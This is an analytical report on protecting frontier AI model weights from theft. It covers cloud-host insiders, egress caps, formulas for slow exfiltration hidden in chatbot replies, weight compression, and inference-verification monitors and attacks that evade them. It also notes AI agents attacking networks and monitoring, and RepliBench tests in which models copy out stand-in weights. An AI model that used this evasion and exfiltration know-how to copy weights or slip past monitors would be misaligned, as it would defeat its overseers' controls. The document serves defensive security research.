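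When Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft in late 2025, critics argued that it was probably violating its own policy. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and a cloud company could in principle field one. The critics said that if a senior executive ordered a theft, such a team could get unlimited physical access to the machines that run Claude, and it is very hard to stop someone with that access from reading a machine's memory. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, so they might have a motive. The critics thought such a theft unlikely because of the consequences for a company that got caught, but they objected that Anthropic had promised protection it probably could not provide.

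A senior member of Anthropic's security team replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including clouds. Another employee replied that the scenario was out of scope because a May 2025 amendment had excluded sophisticated insiders. This employee took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had such access. The employee also thought that others who could log in to the same machines would probably find it quite difficult to steal the weights, but was not confident of this.

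Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider refers to access to systems that process weights, which could include a host's data-centre staff and executives. If it does include them, the standard does not commit Anthropic to stopping them. If it includes only people with authorised access, the standard covers attacks by the rest of the host's workforce, and Anthropic needs evidence that the host's controls would stop them. Anthropic's February 2026 report repeats the definition without mentioning hosts' staff.

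There is some evidence about those controls from Amazon, which designed the Nitro System underlying its cloud servers so that none of its staff can read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. The critics answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking such protections. NCC Group's finding, which covers only Amazon, makes theft by an ordinary technician look unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about a skilled team with its employer's support and physical access to the machine.

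Anthropic requires penetration tests of its partners and tells them to protect against insiders and keep audit logs. In 2025, it did not say who carries out the tests, whether the testers act as the host's employees, or whether Anthropic sees the results. ai.rud.is reports that by August 2026 Anthropic expected its exposure to grow as it added computing power from providers whose security was at different stages of development. The insider and supplier scenarios that the Bank of England recommends would fit this case well, but a host that agreed to such a test might not want an outsider to publish the result.

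### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators might be able to supply some of the missing information. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each work inside the company within an agreed scope. It is unclear whether either arrangement covers weight security.

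METR's earlier work mostly concerned what AI models do, not what thieves could take. Two METR staff and a contractor spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the company's agents had behaved when they attacked another company (METR, 2026). When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic shared evidence that it had not made public (METR, 2026). The three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's internal monitoring come closer to a test of weight security because they probed a defence. The other three groups at OpenAI are also better known for studying models than for breaking into networks.

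Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, may also request an external review of the risk reports. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August edition.

An evaluator with an employee's access would only need to read the red team's reports. The evaluator could then publish what the flag was, how far the team got and the largest volume of data it moved, without revealing the team's route. Even with that access, the evaluator could not open the weights alone, because Anthropic's own staff need a second person's approval.

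## How hard is it to move model weights out over a network unnoticed?

Since no developer has published a full-size transfer test, the public evidence consists of arithmetic and experiments on small open-weight models. Transfer time is the file size divided by the connection speed. A defender can lengthen it by slowing the connection, and a thief can shorten it by shrinking the file or using several connections at once.

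If nobody slows the connection, the size of the weights is not much of an obstacle. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 3.6 terabytes. Copying it takes eight hours at one gigabit per second, a speed many households can buy. At 100 gigabits per second, which is common in data centres, it takes under five minutes, so the thief could finish before anyone reads the first alert.

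### Caps on outgoing data

An egress limit slows the transfer of data out of a network. Anthropic introduced its limits in May 2025, among more than 100 new security controls. It called the limits preliminary and experimental, but presented many of the other controls as established good practice. It hoped eventually to set the rates so low that a thief who had already compromised much of the company would still find it very hard to get the weights out before someone noticed. To set a limit, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its detection of intruders.

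In February 2026 Anthropic claimed only that the limits make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It has not published a rate, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out stricter requirements, meant to let a developer resist the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It was written for a nonprofit task force, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. The weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single site, inside a larger network with no outside connections. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would cap the rate at which data can leave. The cap falls under an existing US government control, SC-7(10), which also calls for periodic exfiltration tests.

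A hardware cap limits how much a thief can take even if nobody notices the theft, whereas an alarm helps only if someone responds in time. Thiergart and colleagues say each developer should set the cap's rate according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

Suppose a developer wants to limit outbound traffic so that copying the full 3.6-terabyte model would take one year. The model is 2.88 × 10¹³ bits and a year is about 31.5 million seconds, so the cap must be about 0.9 megabits per second, or just under 10 gigabytes a day. A one-kilobyte flag is 8,000 bits and would pass through this cap in about 9 milliseconds, or 9 seconds if the cap were a thousand times stricter. Extracting the flag therefore doesn't show a red team whether the cap works or is even switched on. The gigabyte of mock data that CISA's team sent out would have taken nearly two and a half hours under the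 same cap, so a much faster transfer would have shown that the cap was missing.

A year is an arbitrary target. The transfer only has to take longer than the defenders need to find the intruder and cut the connection. If they could reliably do that within 30 days, a cap of about 11 megabits per second would be enough for this model.

If the thief could compress the weights 32-fold, the 30-day cap would have to fall to about 0.35 megabits per second and the one-year cap to about 0.03, roughly the speed of a mid-1990s dial-up modem. A developer should therefore calculate the cap from the smallest version of the weights that a thief would still want.

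The number of places that hold the weights also matters. A thief who controlled ten enclaves, each with its own one-year cap, could take a different tenth of the model from each and finish in about five weeks. To prevent this, the developer would have to divide a single allowance among the ten enclaves.

A developer that sends new models to several data centres needs a legitimate channel for moving terabytes of weights, and a thief who could use that channel would not face the cap. Thiergart and colleagues would forbid network connections between enclaves and require encrypted physical media for anything too large for the cap. This closes the network route but makes the couriers and their disks worth attacking. It would also burden developers, who now train some models across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues concede in their draft that such training may prove infeasible under the rule.

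Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of safety goals that the company updates through the year, gives some idea of how practical isolated networks are. In May 2026 the company doubted that they would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments, mainly to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to move inference systems into isolated environments in the near future. It had put less work into the physical security they would need.

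### When the replies outweigh the weights

The SL5 draft explicitly assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. Where this is false, the draft calls for other controls. The assumption suits the draft's main case, a company that uses its best models mostly for its own AI research, because most of what those models write can stay inside. The company can discard the models' intermediate reasoning, combine results before sending them out, or move systems that use a lot of data into the enclave.

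A popular chatbot would need a much higher cap. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a service with 100 million daily users, each of whom receives about ten pages of text a day. That is only 30 kilobytes per user, but 3 terabytes in total, nearly as much as the 3.6-terabyte model. The one-year cap from the example above would allow enough text for about 330,000 of these users. If each user also received one picture a day, the daily total would rise to about 150 terabytes, or 42 copies of the model.

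A developer can shrink the replies as well. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this. A common compression program reduces most text to about a third of its size, and methods that use a language model to predict the text reduce it to about a tenth. If the model first rewrites its answer more briefly, the result can be about 3% of the original size, although the user no longer gets the original wording. At 3%, the daily 3 terabytes become 90 gigabytes. With a daily cap at that level, a thief who used the entire allowance and left nothing for the users would need 40 days to copy 3.6 terabytes.

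Their most extreme method sends ten bits per question. A small model outside the protected area drafts an answer and puts ten yes-or-no questions about it to the large model. With Claude Haiku as the small model and Claude Opus as the large one, this closed 23% to 72% of the performance gap between them on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But on three of the eight benchmarks, Haiku did at least as well when it answered its own questions, so part of the gain came from thinking longer rather than from Opus. Few customers would accept this as a substitute for the large model, but it might do for a model too dangerous to expose in any other way.

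For an ordinary public service, a cap on total traffic volume is not enough to prevent theft, because a thief may be able to stay below it by hiding the weights in traffic that the developer has to let through.

### A model of a slow theft

Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take. They assume that the intruder already controls an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights, which means that the first three steps of the theft are complete. The intruder cannot carry out a disk or open a private connection, because the defender inspects all outgoing traffic and has sized the connection to what customers need. What remains is to hide the data in replies to accounts that the intruder controls. The time needed is

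days = (size × compression factor) ÷ (output per user per day × accounts × hidden share)

where the compression factor is the fraction of the original size that remains, and the hidden share is the fraction of each reply that can carry stolen data. If the defender has the same chance of discovering the theft every day, then

chance of success = (1 − daily detection rate)^days

The second formula is an estimate of p₄, the chance of carrying the weights out unnoticed.

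Brown and colleagues assume the weights take up 3.6 terabytes, as in the earlier example, which they take as a rough guide to GPT-4. They allow the thief up to 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of daily users, and a hidden share of up to 10%. They set the daily detection rate at 0.1%. With text alone, the thief gets 600 megabytes a day, needs 6,000 days (more than 16 years), and has about a 0.25% chance of success. If the thief first shrinks the weights 32-fold, the time falls to about 188 days and the chance of success rises to 83%.

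Putting their other estimates of daily use into the same formulas gives the rest of this table.

| What an average user receives each day | Time at full size | Chance of success | Time at 1/32 of the size | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.25% | 188 days | 83% |
| The same and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | 99.98% |
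| The same and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 99.98% | 7 minutes | over 99.99% |

The kind of output matters even more than compression. Outputting a single picture a day makes the theft about 50 times faster. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest that developers separate the servers that hold a language model's weights from those that assemble pictures, speech and video. Data could then leave the first group only at the low rate of text output.

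The last row also shows the weakest part of the model, which is that the daily detection rate is the same whether the thief takes 600 megabytes a day or several terabytes. A faster theft therefore always looks safer. In reality a faster theft should be easier to notice, so a thief would have to trade speed against the risk of detection. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also leave out the computing the thief would have to do inside the victim's network to shrink the weights, which could attract attention.

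The 0.1% daily chance of being caught is also an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. Raising it to 1% cuts the period a thief has even odds of surviving from 693 days to 69, and the chance of finishing the 188-day theft from 83% to 15%. The number of accounts matters just as much. With 2,000 instead of 200,000, the same theft would take about 51 years. Since 200,000 accounts and a 10% hidden share are both upper limits, the 188 days are closer to a thief's best case than to a forecast.

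Still, the model is useful for showing which quantities a transfer test should try to measure.

### How much smaller the weights can get

The 32-fold reduction needs separate evidence. Ordinary compression can only go so far because users want quick answers from the compressed model, but a thief can spend time and computing power repairing the copy afterwards. Brown and colleagues tested how much such repair helps on two small Alibaba models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores about 25%.

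| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5% | none |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% | 8.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5% | none |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% | 9.3 |
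| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% | 22.0 |

(Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits as a 16-fold reduction, but 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14.)

A 32-fold reduction leaves half a bit per parameter, slightly less than in any of these tests. Qwen2-1.5B lost 8 points at a somewhat smaller reduction, so the 83% chance of success is the chance of stealing a damaged model. If a large model behaved like Qwen2-1.5B, a thief who wanted to keep the loss below 2 points could compress it only about 14-fold. The theft would then take 431 days and have a 65% chance of success. If the large model behaved like Qwen2-7B, it would lose 9 points even at a 7-fold reduction, and the theft would take about 850 days, with a 43% chance of success.

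It is hard to tell which of the two is the better guide. The larger model did worse, but Brown and colleagues needed only 50 million tokens of training text to repair it, compared with a billion for the smaller one. They also have evidence that larger models are easier to compress. They compressed Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction, and the recovered weights stayed close to the originals. But they did not check whether the compressed model could still answer questions, and a small average error in the weights can do a lot of damage if it affects the most important ones. MMLU is also a forgiving test. Someone who steals a frontier model in 2026 probably wants it for long programming or research tasks, in which small errors accumulate, and nobody has shown how well those abilities survive a 32-fold reduction.

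The published files of some large models, such as Kimi K3, already use only about 4 bits per parameter, so applying a 32-fold reduction to their size would count the same saving twice. At half a bit per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 175 gigabytes, about one-ninth the size of its published files. Stealing it would take 292 days on the text-only assumptions above.

A developer might slow a theft by making its weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues tried this by retraining a small model, but it became only 3% to 10% harder to compress. If the compressed file grew by 10%, the 188-day theft would take less than three weeks longer. They had more success with a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy originated. The mark survived further training, although they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. It would not stop a transfer, but it could help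 a developer recognise a stolen copy and find out which server it came from.

### Checking the replies

Defenders may have more room to improve the remaining term in the first formula, the hidden share. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that relies on a language model's replies being nearly reproducible. A model picks each word partly at random, but the random choices come from a starting number, the seed, which the developer can record. A separate, trusted server can then run the same model on the same prompt with the same seed and compare the results. Honest replies do not always match exactly, because computers differ slightly in how they round numbers. An intruder who wants to escape notice has to stay within this natural variation, which limits how much hidden information the replies can carry.

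Rinberg and colleagues measured the bound on models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. They found that less than 0.5% of the information in replies from the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could be stolen data without the check flagging it. This makes a thief at least 200 times slower than one who could use the whole reply. Under their assumptions, the bound holds for any method of hiding data, and they expect real attackers to get less out than it allows. The paper gives two figures for how often the check wrongly flags output, 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction. Staff would have 100 times as many false alarms to review at the higher rate.

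Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a one-terabyte model on a service with "1000Gb" of traffic a day, where the check extends the theft from about one day to more than 200. "Gb" normally means gigabits, but they must mean gigabytes, because elsewhere in the paper they assume one terabyte of text a day. At 1,000 gigabits (125 gigabytes) a day, the theft would take eight days without the check and more than four years with it.

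If the hidden share in Brown and colleagues' model is 0.5% instead of 10%, every theft takes 20 times as long. Stealing the compressed weights then takes 3,750 days, or more than ten years, instead of 188 days, and the chance of success falls from 83% to about 2%. The comparison is rough because the two papers define the share slightly differently, but it suggests that checking the replies could cancel most of what a thief gains from compression.

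The check doesn't have to take much computation, because a model needs less to read a finished reply than to write it, and the trusted server only has to check a random sample. A service that sends one terabyte of text a day, at 2 kilobytes per message, sends about 500 million messages. If 1% of them carried stolen data, checking one message in 5,000 would catch about a thousand of these every day.

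However, the bound holds only if other parts of the system are secure. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the intruder has not compromised the checking server, cannot alter the logs and cannot predict which messages the server will sample. They also assume that the only outgoing data are replies to real prompts, and that the intruder has no physical access and no side channel, such as the timing of the replies. The check would not detect a thief who copies the weights from a backup or sends them over a connection that carries no replies.

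The bound also doesn't apply to a thief who is willing to be noticed. Such a thief could replace whole replies with stolen data and hope to finish before anyone reacts. On a service that sends 3 terabytes of text a day, the 3.6-terabyte model would take 29 hours to send, and a copy 32 times smaller would take less than an hour. Customers would see nonsense and the check would flag it at once, but staff would have to respond very quickly. Rinberg and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. The developer could hold back replies until they pass the check, which would slow the service. Otherwise, it still needs a cap on the total data sent to give staff time to act.

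Rinberg and colleagues measured the 200-fold slowdown with ordinary prompts. They allow for an attacker who also controls the prompts, but they left the effect of hostile prompts as an open question. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found across six models that such an attacker can roughly double the leak, which cuts the slowdown to between 60-fold and 118-fold. In the one-terabyte example, the theft would then take two to four months, compared with more than six months at the 200-fold slowdown and one day with no slowdown.

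Keri Warr, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, works at Anthropic, which has since begun to use the idea. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a prototype that runs on its production inference and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company also began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic did not report a leak rate or any red-team attempt to get data past the prototype.

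A working alarm also needs a rule for combining weak evidence from many replies, which the 2025 paper left to each developer. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, show that the obvious rule, raising an alarm at the first reply with a token in the most suspicious class, works badly. It raised a false alarm in at least 98% of the honest streams of 250 replies and missed every theft by an intruder who did not know the seed. Their own method adds up the evidence across replies and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as the prompts and software stay as they were during calibration. It caught the same intruder every time, typically within 6 to 14 replies.

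An intruder who knew the seed did better, and on Qwen3-30B-A3B could leak about 0.03 bits per token for 250 replies without setting off the alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that rates this low might slow the theft of weights enough but would not protect small secrets. A 32-character flag like the one in the earlier example contains 128 bits. Leaking it at 0.03 bits per token would take about 4,200 tokens, or some six pages of text, which a single account could receive in a day. Leaking the 3.6-terabyte model, even after a 32-fold reduction, would take 200,000 accounts about 60 years at ten pages a day each.

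## Have thieves taken this much data, or model weights, before?

In its 2024 study, RAND assumed that the size of frontier models makes stealing them "easier to monitor or prevent". If so, thefts of several terabytes should be rare, or the victims should notice them quickly. Past cases give a rough test, though some figures for the amount of data stolen are unreliable.

### Thefts of terabytes and petabytes

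The clearest case is in *APT1* (2013), a report by the American security firm Mandiant on a hacking group it believed to be Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant observed the group stealing 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from a single organisation over ten months, an average of about 21 gigabytes a day, or 2 megabits per second. At that pace, a thief would need five and a half months to copy the 3.6-terabyte model from the earlier examples, 73 days to copy Kimi K3's published files, and just over five days to copy a version of the first model compressed 32-fold.

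An average of two megabits per second is about twice the one-year egress limit calculated earlier and less than a fifth of the 30-day limit. The rate was probably higher at times, because Mandiant found that the group returned to its victims from time to time. If all the data had left during one hour each day, the rate in that hour would have been about 48 megabits per second.

The group kept its access to a victim for 356 days on average, and in one case for almost five years. If the daily chance of detection is constant, the average time to detection is one divided by that chance, so 356 days implies a daily chance of about 0.28%. Brown and colleagues assumed 0.1% in their model of a slow theft. At 0.28%, a thief would have a 59% chance of finishing the 188-day theft, compared with 83% in the original estimate.

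This is only a loose check. The hackers may have left some networks without being noticed, and Mandiant's average covers only 91 of 141 victims, omitting those where the group was still active or the end date was unknown. Both points suggest that the true detection rate was lower than 0.28%. But a developer that monitors its weight servers closely should detect intruders more often than these companies did.

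Long intrusions have continued since then. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), the RAND study's lead author described the attack through SolarWinds, a supplier of network-management software. The intruders had about 14 months of undetected access to their victims and disguised their communications as the software's normal traffic. Nevo said they took very large amounts of information, but there is no reliable total for calculating a rate.

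A theft from the CIA shows that limiting network traffic does little to stop someone who can carry data out on a disk. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an employee stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in spring 2016 from a network on which the agency developed hacking tools. The range is wide because the agency did not monitor what users did on the network. It also had no effective controls on removable media, and users shared administrators' passwords. Yet the network was accredited and met all the agency's requirements at the time. The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools.

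The same theft also provides some evidence for RAND's claim. The CIA judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have Gold, the folder that held the finished versions of the tools. One reason was that Gold took up several terabytes, which made it harder to export. But the folder was also better protected, and WikiLeaks had published older tools even though Gold contained newer ones that were easier to use. Size may therefore have contributed little to keeping Gold safe.

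Thieves have claimed far larger volumes in more recent cases. The criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have taken at least 700 terabytes, and possibly a petabyte (1,000 terabytes), from the Canadian outsourcing company Telus Digital, according to ThaiCERT's *ShinyHunters Claims Theft of Up to 1 Petabyte of Data from Telus* (2026). In March 2026 the company confirmed unauthorised access to a limited number of systems, according to Constantinescu's *Telus Digital data breach confirmed after ShinyHunters claims 1PB theft* (2026). It has not confirmed the volume. A few cloud storage systems can hold a petabyte, so a theft of that size is still possible.

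The group entered with Google Cloud credentials it had found in data from an earlier breach, according to BeyondMachines' *Telus Digital Confirms Data Breach Following 1 Petabyte Theft Claim by ShinyHunters*. The intrusion reportedly lasted several months and became public after the group demanded $65 million. Model weights in cloud storage could be stolen the same way, because cloud storage can send large files quickly to anyone with valid credentials. Anthropic's rule that its systems reject sensitive requests from unapproved networks should help against this kind of attack.

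The largest claimed theft is from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, China. *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* (Yee, CNN, April 2026) reported that a seller was offering more than 10 petabytes of data from the centre. A person claiming to be the hacker said they entered through a compromised remote-access VPN and spent about six months extracting the data. Dakota Cary of the security firm SentinelOne explained that the hacker had spread the transfer over many servers, so that no single destination received a conspicuous amount. An alarm that measures the total traffic leaving a network would be harder to avoid in this way.

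CNN could not verify the theft, although several experts thought the samples were genuine. Samples can show where data came from, but not how much more the seller has. Storing 10 petabytes would take 500 disks of 20 terabytes each, which is possible but difficult for a small group. The seller also had a motive to exaggerate.

The table compares these cases with the 3.6-terabyte model. It treats "several months" at Telus Digital as three to six months.

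| Victim | Volume taken | Average rate | Time for 3.6 terabytes at that rate | How the theft became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One victim of APT1 | 6.5 terabytes, compressed | 21 gigabytes a day | 5.5 months | Mandiant investigated |
| CIA | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | Unknown | Unknown | WikiLeaks announced it |
| Telus Digital | 700 terabytes to 1 petabyte, claimed | 4 to 11 terabytes a day | 8 to 22 hours | The thieves demanded money |
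| Tianjin centre | 10 petabytes, claimed | 55 terabytes a day | 1.6 hours | The seller posted samples |

Even if the Telus and Tianjin thieves exaggerated a hundredfold, each took more data than the 3.6-terabyte model contains. So size alone does not prevent the theft of several terabytes. RAND's claim may still be true where a defender measures outgoing traffic and reacts to it. The CIA did neither on the network it lost data from, and the organisation that CISA tested in 2022 did not react to a gigabyte of mock data.

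These networks also differ from a weight server. Companies send email, backups, video and customer files to many destinations, and an extra 21 gigabytes a day could easily go unnoticed among them. A supercomputing centre with more than 6,000 clients presumably sends out huge results routinely. A machine that only trains models has fewer reasons to send data to the internet, so the same transfer should be easier to notice. On an inference server that sends out 3 terabytes of text a day, 21 gigabytes would be 0.7% of the total, but the thief would have to disguise it as text for customers.

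A thief copying weights at APT1's pace would also risk the developer replacing the model during those five and a half months. The thief would then have only part of the old model, which is close to worthless and would be of little use in completing a copy of the new one.

### Leaked model weights

Most known leaks of weights involved much smaller files that the developers had already given to other people. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, arguably two. The models are Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model known as miqu.

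In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. The next month someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, as CyberScoop reported. The researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked copy with Meta's official one and found them identical, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The largest version had 65 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 130 gigabytes, about a twenty-eighth of the size of the 3.6-terabyte model.

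Two US senators later complained to Meta that its vetting seemed minimal and that the full model had appeared online within days (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Nevo was less concerned and told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta had given the model to almost anyone who asked politely and planned to release it anyway.

Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, appeared in January 2024. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly", VentureBeat reported. The model had 70 billion parameters, so even at 16 bits each it would have taken up only 140 gigabytes. According to The Decoder, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in most early tests, and beat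 every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. The watermark may have helped Mistral recognise its model.

Neither leak required anyone to get the weights past the developer's defences, because Meta and Mistral had sent out copies themselves and, in each case, a recipient passed one on. The leaks therefore provide no evidence about p₄, the chance of carrying weights out of a production cluster unnoticed. They do show that a developer can lose control of its weights through one careless recipient.

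Two leaks of image models are also on record. Stable Diffusion reached 4chan in August 2022, before its planned release, according to the AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*. The second leak was closer to an ordinary theft. NovelAI, a story- and image-generating service, announced in October 2022 that someone had broken into its code repositories. Its owner, Anlatan, asked GitHub to remove links posted by a user who it said was distributing "our model and development code". Image models of that period typically took up a few gigabytes, so even this intrusion is weak evidence about whether thieves could move terabytes.

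As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a confirmed theft of a frontier developer's closely guarded weights, but companies have reported related losses. Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The "model theft" in that title refers to Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies used networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities from its replies.

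This practice, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers without obtaining the weights, is called distillation. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation requires no break-in, which may partly explain why no theft of frontier weights has come to light. The slow theft that Brown and colleagues modelled requires an intruder to control many accounts, and if the accusations are true, some companies can already run large networks of accounts.

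### Thefts that nobody reports

Thefts do not reliably become public, which makes the absence of a reported theft less reassuring. In the CIA, Telus and Tianjin cases, and in the LLaMA and miqu leaks, people learned of the loss because someone published data or tried to make money from it. A state that stole weights to run them in secret would have no reason to do either. The CIA wrote that if a state had taken its tools without publishing them, "we might still be unaware of the loss". This admission became public only after the CIA's report appeared as evidence in a court case and Senator Ron Wyden obtained a redacted excerpt, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

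Victims may also know about a theft and not disclose it. Suno, which makes an AI music generator, discovered an intrusion in November 2025, but the public did not hear about it until July 2026. Suno said the incident mainly involved outdated source code, according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*. A developer that lost its best model's weights would have more to explain, and might also want to keep the loss quiet while it investigated.

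The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has already stolen a certain model, and a 20% chance that such a theft would have become public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower that 10% estimate only to 8.2%, because 0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.082. Both starting figures are invented, but the estimate will not fall much unless most such thefts become public.

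The record also leaves out thefts that failed. A company that blocks a transfer after 50 gigabytes has little reason to announce it, and journalists are more likely to report the theft of a petabyte than a failed attempt. Nobody knows how many large thefts went undetected or how many attempts defenders stopped, so we can't calculate a success rate from these cases. They show that thieves can take terabytes from poorly monitored networks, but not how often thieves would succeed against a developer with strict egress limits.

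Even a strict egress limit would also not have stopped the leaks by authorised recipients, or the theft from the CIA if the employee used a disk. A portable drive can hold 3.6 terabytes. For these routes, the number of people with access matters more than the speed of the connection. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of an employer that is 98% sure it can trust each of the 50 employees who can read the weights. If the employees' decisions are independent, the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

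Requiring two people to cooperate, as Anthropic's approval rule is meant to do, would lower the risk considerably. On the same assumptions, there is about a 26% chance that at least two of the 50 would be willing, and they would still have to find each other. A dishonest employee might instead trick an honest colleague into approving the request.

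## How well do replica environments predict what happens in a production cluster?

Developers can't get a success rate from past thefts, but they can measure one in a replica environment by having a red team attack it repeatedly and resetting the machines between attempts. How well that rate predicts the outcome of attacks on the production cluster depends on what the replica leaves out.

No AI developer appears to have published results from a replica of its own cluster. The nearest public evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for attack and defence exercises. A range usually imitates a type of organisation, so it is a rougher guide to a real network than a replica of that network would be.

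### Building and scoring a cyber range

Builders of a range create virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share real hardware, and connect them in a private network. They install ordinary business software, invent staff accounts and passwords, and usually leave a series of weaknesses that leads to a target. They then save a copy of the whole network so that every attacker faces the same one. The attacker gets a written goal and a machine with hacking tools. In the ranges at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, attackers start with initial access to the network, so they skip much of the first step of a theft.

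Evaluators may count flags captured, machines taken over or steps completed, and the choice can change how serious a result looks. The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The goal is to take sensitive data from a protected database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The three successes account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the other seven attempts must have averaged about 18, more than half of the 32, without taking the data.

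In RepliBench, which AISI released in 2025, AI models tried to copy stand-in weights out of simulated systems, so the target was closer to real weights. AISI's later simulated company networks are more demanding, but their targets are a database and a password, neither of which resembles terabytes of weights.

### What a replica leaves out

A replica of an AI cluster would probably lack most of the following, because they are expensive to copy or because nobody knows about them.

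| Missing from the replica | Attack in the replica | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The volume of data | Easier | The team can copy a small target in seconds, below any egress limit or alarm on volume |
| Normal traffic | Harder to hide | A transfer stands out on a quiet network, if anyone is watching |
| Staff who respond | Easier | Nobody investigates an alarm, changes a stolen password or cuts a connection |
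| Cloud partners | Usually harder | The team can't enter through a host's staff or systems, though it also has fewer boundaries to cross |
| Years of configuration errors | Harder | The replica has no forgotten accounts or old exceptions to the rules |
| Unknown dependencies | Usually harder | Builders can't copy a supplier or program they don't know about, so the team can't attack through it |

These effects apply to different steps of a theft, so they don't cancel out. Without the errors, partners and dependencies of a production cluster, a replica is likely to understate an attacker's chances of getting in and reaching the weights (p₁ and p₂). It is also likely to overstate the chance of carrying the weights out unnoticed (p₄), if it tests that step at all, because it lacks real data volumes and staff.

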